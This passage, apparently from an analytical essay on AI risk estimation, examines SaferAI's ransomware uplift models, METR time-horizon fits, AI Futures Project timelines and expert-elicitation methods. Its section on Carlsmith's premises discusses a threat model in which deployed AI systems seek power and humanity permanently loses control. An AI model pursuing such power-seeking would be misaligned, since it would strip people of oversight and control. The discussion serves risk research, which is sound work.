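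Bands suit the quality of the evidence better than a single dollar figure does. In the pilot study, a band from 10% to 100% would have covered both groups' answers for the hardest task. But bands hide changes that matter. In the worked example, $150 million and $210 million both fall in the band from $100 million to $1 billion, so an assessor would record no uplift, while a rise from $95 million to $105 million would move the scenario up a level. Bands are adequate for finding the few scenarios that could be catastrophic, but a company needs finer estimates to tell whether a new safeguard has cut the expected damage by a third.

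## How much of a formal model is itself expert judgement?

SaferAI's team made its own judgements about ransomware before it asked experts for success rates. It chose nine scenarios, divided each attack into steps and picked two benchmarks. A model fitted to records needs no expert panel, but somebody still has to choose the records and the curve. If choices like these largely determine the answer, a formal model is just a slower way of producing an opinion, and an analyst might as well ask for a holistic estimate.

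### The choices, and what could check them

Incident records offer a partial check on the list of scenarios. If a tenth of last year's attacks fit none of the scenarios, the list is too short. But the records don't include attacks that nobody has tried yet, and analysts may choose scenarios because they are convenient to model. Touzet and colleagues complain that AI risk analysts decide what to quantify based more on what they can measure than on which scenarios matter most.

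The modeller then decides which variables to include and how to link them. Experiments can test some of the links. Suppose 100 volunteer teams try two hacking exercises, and half the teams solve each one. If the exercises required unrelated skills, about 25 teams would solve both. If 40 do, a model that treats the corresponding steps as independent is wrong. The experiment would not reveal that the model had left out a variable, such as defenders' use of AI.

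The shape of the distributions matters most for extreme losses, where data are scarcest. For example, two invented curves for the cost of a ransomware attack, a lognormal and a power law, could both put half of all attacks above $1 million and 5% above $20 million. The chance of a loss above $1 billion would then be about 1 in 13,000 under the lognormal and 1 in 400 under the power law. Among 200 recorded attacks, we would expect about one loss above $100 million under the lognormal and about three under the power law, so the records would be little help in choosing between them.

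Anyone fitting a trend also has to decide which data to use and how far back to go. The usual check is to fit the model to earlier data and see how well it predicts later data. The choice of input values is often the easiest to check, because researchers can measure some of them directly in a trial and use seed questions to identify experts to distrust.

Several rival models may pass all these checks, and someone then has to decide how much weight to give each. The best guide is the accuracy of their past predictions, if there are any.

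### The case for calling all of it judgement

In *The Concept of Probability in Safety Assessments of Technological Systems* (1990), the nuclear safety engineer George Apostolakis treated probability as a state of knowledge, as Kaplan and Garrick had. Statistics still matter on this view, because a rational person changes their probabilities when new data arrive. But an analyst who uses the failure record of one pump to estimate the reliability of another has already judged the two to be similar enough. Apostolakis still saw value in the assessments, and thought analysts should openly treat their probabilities as degrees of belief, which would let them combine expert opinion and statistics within one theory.

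Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith argue in *Escape from Model-Land* (2019) that a probability computed by a model describes "model-land", the imaginary world in which the model's assumptions are true. Somebody still has to work out what it implies about the real world. For problems like weather forecasting, a forecaster can do this by making many predictions and checking them. For problems like long-range climate projection, the outcomes come too late or too rarely, so an expert has to judge how far to trust the model. On this view, even a model with perfectly measured inputs would need expert judgement to interpret its output.

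The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission combined operating records with expert judgement in NUREG-1150, its 1990 study of severe accidents at five American nuclear plants. The records could show how often pumps and valves failed, but there were no comparable records of what happens inside a reactor as its core melts, or of whether the containment building would hold. The Commission's analysts asked panels of experts for probability distributions on such questions, averaged them with equal weights, and ran the model many times with values drawn from the results. After critics objected to how a 1987 draft had handled expert opinion, the analysts adopted a more formal elicitation procedure for the final version.

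NUREG-1150 depended on expert judgement but, as in SaferAI's method, no expert had to estimate the total risk. A containment specialist, for example, only had to answer questions about containment.

Even when its inputs are expert judgements, a formal model forces its maker to be consistent. Respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected machines to master all tasks decades before they could do all jobs, but a model that computed the second date from the first could not have produced that result. A model also exposes assumptions to critics, and it can give an answer that its maker didn't expect or want. Most importantly, data can show that parts of the model are wrong.

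Forecasts of AI progress are a good test of both views. Assessments of AI risk use them because the danger in a given year depends on what AI systems can do by then. Several of the modellers have also published their revisions.

### One set of measurements, three growth rates

The testing organisation METR measures the time horizon of AI systems. This is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on a larger set of tasks and calculated how long the horizon takes to double. The answer depends heavily on the first year in the fit. The last two columns extend each trend from a hypothetical horizon of 10 hours:

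| Data from | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196.5 days | 36 hours | 131 hours |
| 2023 onwards | 130.8 days | 69 hours | 479 hours |
| 2024 onwards | 88.6 days | 174 hours | 3,022 hours |

After two years, AI systems would be able to do about three weeks of skilled work under the slowest trend and a year and a half of it under the fastest.

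Choosing a start year means deciding whether something changed in 2024. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that something had, noting that companies began to expand reinforcement learning rapidly that year. Because they could not keep up that pace, he leaned towards expecting growth to fall back. He also thought it possible, though not likely, that the speed-up was the start of a much steeper rise. Both explanations fit the past data but lead to very different forecasts.

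An analyst could use new data to choose between the three trends. Suppose the analyst gives them equal weight, and a year later METR measures a horizon of 100 hours, with a 95% chance that the measurement is within a factor of two of the truth. The slowest trend's weight should then fall from a third to under 2%, while the middle trend's rises to about 66% and the fastest trend's stays at about 33%.

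But METR could not have made that measurement with the tasks it had in spring 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The same page reports that an exponential curve fitted the growth in horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejected a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, partly because small changes in the early data would produce very different ceilings. The data can therefore rule out some descriptions of past growth, but they don't show when growth will stop.

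### What METR's correction changed

The time horizon is itself the output of a model. For each AI system, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures on about 230 tasks:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a skilled human, $h$ is the system's 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so the two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter.

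In March 2026, METR (2026) announced that it had corrected a mistake in the fitting. The procedure had included a penalty on large values of $\beta$. This small technical setting acted as an assumption about AI systems, and it made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

METR then tested other choices it could reasonably have made, mostly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The oddest result came when METR changed the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. Opus 4.6 had sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the curve had to be flatter to fit those failures, which raised the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without the failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50%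 at a shorter task length.

METR tested about a dozen alternative curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The curve that predicted best gives all AI systems the same slope. By METR's figures, it puts Opus 4.6's horizon at about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with 12 hours under the standard curve. Several other curves, including the standard one, predicted almost as well, so the test narrowed the choice but still left several plausible curves.

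The measurements also contain expert judgement. METR had successfully timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Where it had both an estimate and a measured time, about 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured time. METR has probably overestimated the length of some of the tasks it lists as longest, which would make the best AI systems look more capable than they are. Its rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's time horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of the size of the effect.

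Most of the reasonable alternatives stayed within METR's existing confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, mainly because of four AI research tasks on which it did unusually well. When METR changed its task set in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR acknowledged that it has no rigid rule for selecting tasks. A main contributor to the original study warned in METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

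### The AI Futures Project's model

METR's curves describe what AI systems can do now. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project use the curves to predict when AI will take over AI research. The first milestone in their model is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human programmers if it had to choose.

The calculation starts by extending METR's trend to estimate when AI will reach the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need. It then adjusts that date for changes in the growth of computing power and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. Later stages cover research taste (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments) and then growth towards superintelligence. A Monte Carlo simulation produces a range of dates. The team says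 that only some of the inputs are based on data and calls the rest "intuitive guesses".

The model's history supports the sceptics in one respect. When the team replaced an earlier version in December 2025, the predicted date for a similar milestone, using Lifland's median inputs, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The team attributed only 0.6 of those five years to AI systems progressing more slowly than the old inputs predicted. About two years came from lowering the estimate of how much partly automated research would speed up progress. The old model had effectively assumed, without the team realising it, that software improvements do not get harder to find.

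But the team could find and fix that error because it had written the model down. An unstated assumption in somebody's intuition would have been much harder to find. Kokotajlo noticed that the new model's dates were later than his instincts suggested, decided that his instincts were probably wrong, and moved his forecast later. Lifland instead used his judgement to adjust the model's result. His version gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes and missing factors. Thompson and Smith think a modeller can't avoid this kind of final adjustment.

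The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both added METR's new results and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also reduced his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

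The update does not give each change's contribution, but a simple exponential trend allows a rough estimate. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching three years from there takes 12.3 doublings, and reaching one year takes 10.7. The shorter doubling time and the lower requirement together bring the date forward by about 25 months. The lower requirement accounts for six to nine of those months (25–35%), depending on which change is applied first. Its share is probably smaller in the full model, because Kokotajlo expects later doublings to be quicker, and those are the ones the lower requirement removes.

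Lifland's forecast moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's, although the update lists no change to Lifland's requirement. This also suggests that the new doubling time mattered more, though the comparison is not controlled because the two men use different inputs.

The new doubling time was still partly a judgement, however, because Kokotajlo had to decide how much weight to give the recent speed-up. His estimate of four months falls between METR's fit from 2024 onwards, which gives just under three months, and the fit to the whole series, which gives six and a half.

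By August, the team was less satisfied with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described "huge weaknesses" in using them to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, including doubt about whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the requirement, based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers. They preferred the second, which has the advantage that researchers can measure this in an experiment.

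New evidence of speed-ups then came from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

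Outside evidence had overridden the model's earlier output within three months. But much of that evidence was an expert estimate with a wide range, and people could weigh it differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi responded to the same METR report by putting the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Finding the judgements that matter

A model with dozens of inputs contains dozens of judgements, but most of them may hardly affect the result. Analysts use sensitivity analysis to find the ones that matter. In the simplest version, they vary one input across its plausible range while holding the others fixed, and record how much the result changes.

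For a model that multiplies independent factors, such as SaferAI's, there is a convenient formula. If each factor $x_i$ is uncertain, the variance of the logarithm of the total damage $D$ is:

$$\text{Var}(\ln D)=\sum_i \text{Var}(\ln x_i)$$

Suppose the analyst knows the number of gangs to within a factor of 1.2, the attempts per gang to within 2, the success rate to within 3 and the damage per success to within 5, all at the same level of confidence. Squaring the logarithms of these factors shows that damage per success accounts for 60% of the variance and the number of gangs for less than 1%. Total damage is uncertain by a factor of about 8. Knowing the exact number of gangs would reduce that factor only to 7.9, while knowing the exact damage per success would reduce it to 3.7.

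The ranges are judgements too. If the analyst is overconfident and the number of gangs is really uncertain by a factor of 10, that number is the most important input, and the analyst has wrongly identified another.

Thomas Kwa applied this kind of analysis to AI timelines in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He found that one of the AI Futures model's 33 inputs, which sets whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, could by itself move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He did not think anyone could estimate that input well from time horizons, so he built a model with eight inputs that doesn't use them:

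$$S'(t)=\left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha}C^{\zeta}S^{1-\beta},\qquad f=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v(\ln CS-\ln E)}}$$

In the first equation, software efficiency $S$ improves faster with more human labour $L$ and computing power $C$. AI can do a fraction $f$ of research tasks, and humans concentrate on the remaining $1-f$, so automating half the tasks doubles their effective labour and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and computing power, and a larger $\beta$ (unrelated to the slope in METR's curve) makes further software improvements harder to find. In the second equation, $f$ rises with effective computing power, $CS$, and reaches one half when $CS$ equals $E$. The parameter $v$ sets how quickly $f$ rises.

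Kwa's median date for 99% automation was in 2032. To find out which inputs mattered, he set one at a time to different values and drew the others from their distributions. The date depended mainly on $\beta$ and $v$. The relative importance of labour and computing power had little effect because both grow quickly in the model.

The result of the second equation depends heavily on $v$. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires about 1,000 times as much effective computing power at the low end of Kwa's range for $1/v$ (1.5), and about 240 million times as much at the high end (4.2). He suggests estimating $v$ by repeating studies of how much AI speeds up work, or by counting how many tasks companies automate each year. A sensitivity analysis can thus show which measurement would be most valuable.

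Varying the inputs a model already has can't reveal a mistake in its structure. Kwa's model has no separate variable for research taste, so no setting of its eight inputs can show what would happen if AI became superhuman at choosing experiments. Kwa also made the deliberately cautious choice of a curve that approaches full automation without reaching it. The AI Futures Project considers it unrealistic that humans will always be better at some important coding tasks, so it lets its curve rise past 100%. Analysts can test a choice like this only by running both versions, as METR did with its curves, and then waiting for evidence.

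Kwa concluded that the AI Futures model's results were fairly robust to simplification. His own model supports this conclusion less strongly than a fully independent one would, because he took its inputs from other timelines models and from asking people. He doubted that anyone could test his model on data from before 2026, since its main effect, AI automating AI research, had barely begun before 2025.

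### How far the claim holds

Somebody chose every part of these models, but some of those choices are much easier to correct than others. METR's choice of curve, for example, was a judgement, and one alternative predicted results on held-out tasks slightly better. Switching to that curve would lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by about 30%. If horizons double every four months, this would move the forecast date of any later milestone back by about two months.

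No test on today's AI systems can show whether the time horizon an Automated Coder needs is closer to one month or to 100 years, the two possibilities Kokotajlo raised in December 2025. On the same exponential trend, they are about ten doublings apart, or nearly three and a half years. When a forecast depends this heavily on one unmeasured input, the modeller should publish the date for several values of that input alongside the median. A reader who disagrees with Kokotajlo about the requirement can then use the rest of his model.

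## Should experts estimate the total risk or its parts?

SaferAI asks experts to estimate the parts of a risk and uses models to compute the total. In 2026, after SaferAI presented the models on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter named Fabien questioned whether this was better than asking experts for the total directly. He guessed that cybersecurity experts would predict the damage more accurately if someone described the AI system to them and asked how much harm it would do.

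### The dispute over SaferAI's models

Fabien's main reason was that the parts affect one another. If AI makes ransomware more profitable, more criminals will take it up, and companies that lose enough money will spend more on defence. An expert who estimates the total can account for both effects. SaferAI's models treat their inputs as independent and assume that defences stay the same.

The worked example from the section on formal models shows how much this can matter. There, AI helped 50 gangs raise their yearly damage from $150 million to $210 million, an uplift of $60 million. If the higher profits attract ten more gangs, the damage rises to $252 million and the uplift to $102 million. If companies also make their networks harder to enter, so that the first step succeeds 30% of the time instead of 40%, the damage falls to $189 million and the uplift to $39 million.

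Fabien listed other effects that could greatly change the total. Governments might intervene if losses became very high, defenders might use AI to find flaws in their own systems, and AI might enable entirely new kinds of attack. He expected an estimate that allowed for such effects, even informally, to be much more accurate than one that left some out to keep the calculation transparent. He said he didn't know the field well.

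SaferAI replied that the experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about. The experts often interpreted even those differently, so a question about the total might leave each of them picturing a different scenario. A model also shows where the risk comes from. The cyber models of Murray and colleagues suggest that AI helps attackers most with three of the 14 tactics: getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. In the ransomware model with human estimates, gaining administrator rights was a bigger obstacle than spreading between machines for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for those with the AI of late 2025. A company can use this to decide what to defend. Experts who estimate the total could say what they think drives it, but nobody could check whether their explanation matched their number.

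SaferAI also argued that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. Fabien thought this was a bad reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every input but would disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model, and asking only narrow questions hides that disagreement. SaferAI answered that the experts might only be imagining different scenarios. It conceded that averaging over different interpretations might even be an advantage, and that it had not compared the two approaches. It hopes to use both, checking models against the direct estimates to find where they are unrealistic, but estimating one scenario with human experts already costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

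An easy first step would be to show the experts the total that their answers imply and ask whether they believe it. Experts who don't believe it would have to point to a wrong input, a missing factor or a different reading of the scenario.

Part of the dispute is about how much the experts know about the AI system. Fabien's experts would know a lot, while SaferAI's know only which benchmark tasks the system can solve. SaferAI agreed that relying on two benchmarks is probably its method's main limitation. This limitation has little to do with splitting the question, because experts could receive a full description of the system and still estimate the parts.

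### What happens when people split a question

SaferAI cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 in support of narrow questions, while acknowledging that they might not apply to its models. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, report a randomised experiment from the same period. They recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's newspaper. Some estimated quantities directly, and others estimated parts that the researchers had chosen, which were then multiplied together. The table gives the average error as a factor, so 2 means an answer twice or half the true value:

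| Quantity | True value | Error when asked directly | Error when split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
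| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting an estimate into parts to help with large, unfamiliar numbers, and it did for five of the six. They report roughly a 20-fold improvement, but they calculated it by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a median improvement of about fourfold. The figure of 1.9 for car accidents is also doubtful, because the spread of answers they report elsewhere implies an average error of at least 2.7.

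For the smaller numbers, splitting the question made the answers worse in three out of four cases. The error for Argentine immigrants grew almost tenfold. People disagreed about each part of that question as much as about the total, so splitting it gave them more chances to be wrong without making any part easier to estimate.

MacGregor and Armstrong found a similar pattern in a 1988 study. For six large and uncertain quantities, splitting the question into parts cut the typical error from a factor of 99 to a factor of 3. For five quantities that were more familiar, it raised the error from a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. This is weaker evidence because they sorted the questions into groups after the study.

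Splitting the questions prevented some enormous errors, but the answers were still imprecise. Across the ten questions in the experiment, 9.0% of the split answers came within 10% of the truth, compared with 10.9% of the direct ones. Both groups were badly overconfident, having expected about a third of their answers to be that close.

MacGregor and Armstrong suggest trying both versions on a small group and asking for the total directly if the direct estimates agree more closely. In their data, the version with closer agreement was also more accurate for nine of the ten quantities. This gives SaferAI a partial answer to Fabien, as long as agreement is measured on the total that each person's parts imply and not only on each part. SaferAI could compute that total for each of its experts and compare the spread with that of direct estimates from a similar group.

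Ransomware damage in dollars is a large and uncertain number, so the experiment gives some support to splitting it. But an investigator who has worked on ransomware for ten years probably has a better feel for the damage than an Oregon student has for the world's wheat harvest. The case for splitting also depends on whether the parts are easier to estimate than the total. The parts of the baseline often are, because police and security companies keep records of gangs and ransoms. There are no such records of how often gangs gain administrator rights with an AI system that can solve a certain hacking exercise, and that may be as hard to estimate as the total damage.

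As a compromise, analysts could build the baseline from its parts, then ask experts for a single number, the factor by which AI will multiply the damage. Experts could account for new gangs and better defences, and the factor would usually be small enough to grasp without splitting it into parts. But this would not show where the uplift comes from, so a company choosing between defences would still need SaferAI's version.

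### When the errors go the same way

Multiplying estimates is safest when their errors are unrelated, because some of them then cancel. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that two overestimates of 20% produce an overestimate of 44%. The effect grows quickly with the number of factors. Suppose an expert knows each of $n$ factors to within a factor of two, and the errors (measured in logarithms) have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. At the same level of confidence, the expert knows the product to within a factor of:

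$$2^{\sqrt{n+n(n-1)\rho}}$$

If six estimates are multiplied together and each is uncertain by a factor of two, the product is uncertain by a factor of about 5.5 if the errors are independent, 24 if their correlation is 0.5, and 64 if they always go the same way. For a best guess of $1 billion, a model that wrongly assumed independence could therefore give a range of $200 million to $5.5 billion when the correct range, with errors that always go the same way, was $16 million to $64 billion.

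An expert's errors about AI and crime probably go in the same direction across steps, because an expert who overestimates how well criminals can use AI will tend to overestimate the chance of success at every step. SaferAI's simulation partly accounts for this by keeping each expert's answers together, but it draws each input independently from that expert's ranges. If the expert is unsure how useful AI is to criminals, the simulation will mostly mix high values for some steps with low values for others, and will rarely produce the case in which AI helps a lot with every step.

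This can make the expected damage too low as well as the range too narrow. Suppose each of the six factors is equally likely to be double its best guess or half of it. If the factors are independent, the average total is 3.8 times the best guess. If they all double or halve together, the total is equally likely to be 64 times the best guess or a sixty-fourth of it, so the average is 32 times the best guess.

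SaferAI says it could link the inputs with copulas, mathematical functions that describe how uncertain quantities vary together. But six factors form 15 pairs, and experts would have to estimate how strongly each pair is linked. SaferAI doubts that copulas would help if experts estimated these links badly. Copulas also wouldn't fully answer Fabien's objection, because they don't explain why profits attract gangs. For that, the model needs an explicit rule linking the number of gangs to the money they make.

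An easier method is to ask experts for separate estimates under a few conditions. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines forecasts in which people estimate a quantity under each condition and the analyst weights the answers by how likely the conditions are. A ransomware expert could fill in the whole model once assuming that criminals find AI easy to use, fill it in again assuming that they don't, and then say how likely each assumption is. This doubles the work, but the expert thinks about two recognisable situations instead of 15 correlations.

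Experts who estimate the total risk directly also have to judge how likely it is that everything goes wrong at once. They do this in their heads, so nobody can check whether they considered it.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Splitting is more controversial for loss of control over AI, where the parts are steps in an argument. SaferAI itself plans a more qualitative approach to that risk. The best-known attempt to quantify it in this way is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a probability for each of six premises about the period up to 2070, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

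1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help them (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but which still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
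5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5%, but Carlsmith did not put much trust in the exact figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

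Critics think a long chain like this makes the total too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, called this error the multiple-stage fallacy. One cause is that people are reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%. If someone gives 90% to each of six premises that should get 99%, the total is 53% instead of 94%. With 12 premises, it is 28% instead of 89%.

People also find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier premises had turned out true. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and that each of three bad events has a 10% chance in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. The first event has a 50% chance. If it happens, the world is probably careless, so the second event's chance rises to 82%, and if that happens too, the third's rises to 89%. The chance of all three is therefore 36.5%. A forecaster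 who failed to update and gave each event a 50% chance would put it at 12.5%.

Carlsmith raised both problems himself and added a third, that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For this reason he thought his 5% should perhaps be a percentage point or two higher. But he argued that asking directly for the total risk has its own bias, because it can hide how many things must happen before a catastrophe occurs. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This result is weak evidence about the fallacy, because he had tried to make all the versions consistent and was already used to thinking in six steps.

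Nate Soares (2021), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate "much too low" in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes this as the difference between a catastrophe that needs all of several conditions and one that any of them can cause. If survival depended on six things that each had an 80% chance of going well, the chance of catastrophe would be 74%.

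Soares's preference for a different structure explains only part of the gap. He also reached his estimate by multiplying premises, giving 85%, 95% and 95% to those in a shorter chain, which implies about 77%. Carlsmith's similar three-premise version gives about 5%, mostly because he thought safe systems might not be much harder to build and humans might well contain the unsafe ones.

### What the superforecasters' answers reveal

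The company Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that their median estimate of the overall probability in May 2023 was 1%, about five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their median estimates for the six premises. This looks like an example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

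But the product of the median forecasts for each premise can differ from the median forecast of the total risk. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 90%, a second gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives both 50%. The median for each premise is 50%, and multiplying the medians gives 25%. Multiplying each forecaster's own answers gives totals of 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%. In the superforecasters' first answers, from September 2022, multiplying the medians gave 0.9%, while the median of their stated totals was 0.3%.

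It is better to compare each person's total with their own answers for the premises. Carlsmith published the first answers of 21 superforecasters, and for about a dozen of them the total is almost exactly the product of their six premise probabilities. They had probably multiplied, so their totals can't show what they would have said if asked directly. Two others gave totals far above their products (15% instead of 0.4%, and 5% instead of 0.007%). Both totals equal the forecaster's answer for the fifth premise. These two may have misread that question as the overall chance that humanity loses power, without assuming that the earlier premises were true. If so, the conditional questions confused them, which is a practical argument against long chains whether or not the multiple-stage fallacy is common.

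The survey also asked respondents whether the total risk calculated from their answers differed from the estimate they would have given directly. They had already estimated the probabilities of the six premises, so even a sincere answer could have been anchored on the calculated total.

The chain still helped locate the disagreement. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower probabilities to the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). Compared with Carlsmith, they thought dangerous systems were more likely to be built, but they also thought humans would usually stop them. Someone comparing only the totals of 1% and 5% might have argued with them about whether such systems were possible. Carlsmith also noted that the sixth premise is largely a question of ethics, on which he saw little reason to defer to forecasters.

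### An experiment that could settle the question

SaferAI and Fabien could resolve much of their disagreement by repeating MacGregor and Armstrong's experiment with cybersecurity experts. An organiser would write questions about totals that will soon be known, such as how much ransomware victims will pay next year, or how many volunteers in an uplift trial will complete a whole simulated attack with help from a particular AI system. The organiser would give every expert the same briefing about the AI, then randomly assign each one to estimate either the total or its parts.

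Experts are scarce, so each should answer half the questions directly and half by estimating the parts, with a different random split for each person. No one should answer the same question both ways, because MacGregor and Armstrong report that in an earlier study, people with two estimates of the same quantity tended to settle somewhere between them.

The number of questions is a bigger obstacle. If splitting gives the better answer three times out of four, about 30 questions would be enough for a good chance of detecting the difference. If it gives the better answer only three times out of five, about 190 would be needed. Questions that depend on the same event each add less evidence, so 30 questions about next year's ransomware would not be enough. The organiser could add questions about cybercrime without AI, which are easier to find, but these would not test how well experts estimate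 uplift.

The result would also depend on who split the question into parts. If experts did badly with SaferAI's four factors, the reason might be that the factors leave out how defenders respond, and a better model might still beat direct estimates. At least two teams should therefore build models for each question. The experiment should also include a third format, in which experts see the total computed from their own parts and may change it if they explain why. This would let them correct for anything the model leaves out, as Lifland did when he moved his forecast later than his model's date. If the corrections usually brought the total closer to the truth, SaferAI could keep its models and add this step at the end.

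## Can language models take the place of human experts?

The elicitations described so far take a lot of experts' time, which limits how often anyone can run them. According to Murray and colleagues, the 50 estimates in SaferAI's model of ransomware against small companies take each expert weeks or months, and the nine models together need thousands of estimates. *Scalable Delphi*, by Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, cites three to four months for a typical three-round Delphi study.

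Lorenz and Fritz then asked language models the same ransomware questions. A complete run took 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. At those prices, an analyst could repeat the elicitation whenever a developer releases a new AI system. Judging the answers' accuracy is much harder, because nobody knows the true values.

### SaferAI's simulated panel

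SaferAI used simulated experts for eight of its nine cyberattack models. It described five security specialists with different backgrounds (personas) and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as each one. It told the model to break the benchmark task into steps, judge their difficulty, give a first estimate, consider what its range implied, and then give a final answer. SaferAI left out the discussion round because a second round hadn't noticeably improved the estimates in early experiments. One human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

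Human experts had also completed the ransomware model, so SaferAI could compare their estimates with the simulated panel's. The simulated panel's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If one panel's figures for two quantities are 70% below the other's, its total is about 11 times lower even if everything else matches. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's.

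The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, possibly because the personas were too similar. The humans put more weight on very large losses as the hypothetical AI system became more capable, but the simulated experts did not. An analyst who relied on the simulated panel to study catastrophes would therefore miss the upper tail of the distribution, where catastrophic losses lie.

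The simulated experts sometimes predicted that a more capable system would help criminals less, which makes little sense when that system can also solve every easier task. But they may not be entirely at fault. SaferAI's ranking of the tasks by difficulty could be wrong, and the human experts, who saw all the tasks together, may have raised their answers for each harder task just to be consistent.

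### Predicting benchmark scores

Lorenz and Fritz built a fuller version of a Delphi study. Five personas receive the evidence and give estimates with reasons. A language model acting as mediator summarises the spread of estimates and the main arguments, without attributing them to anyone or recommending a value. The personas then revise their estimates.

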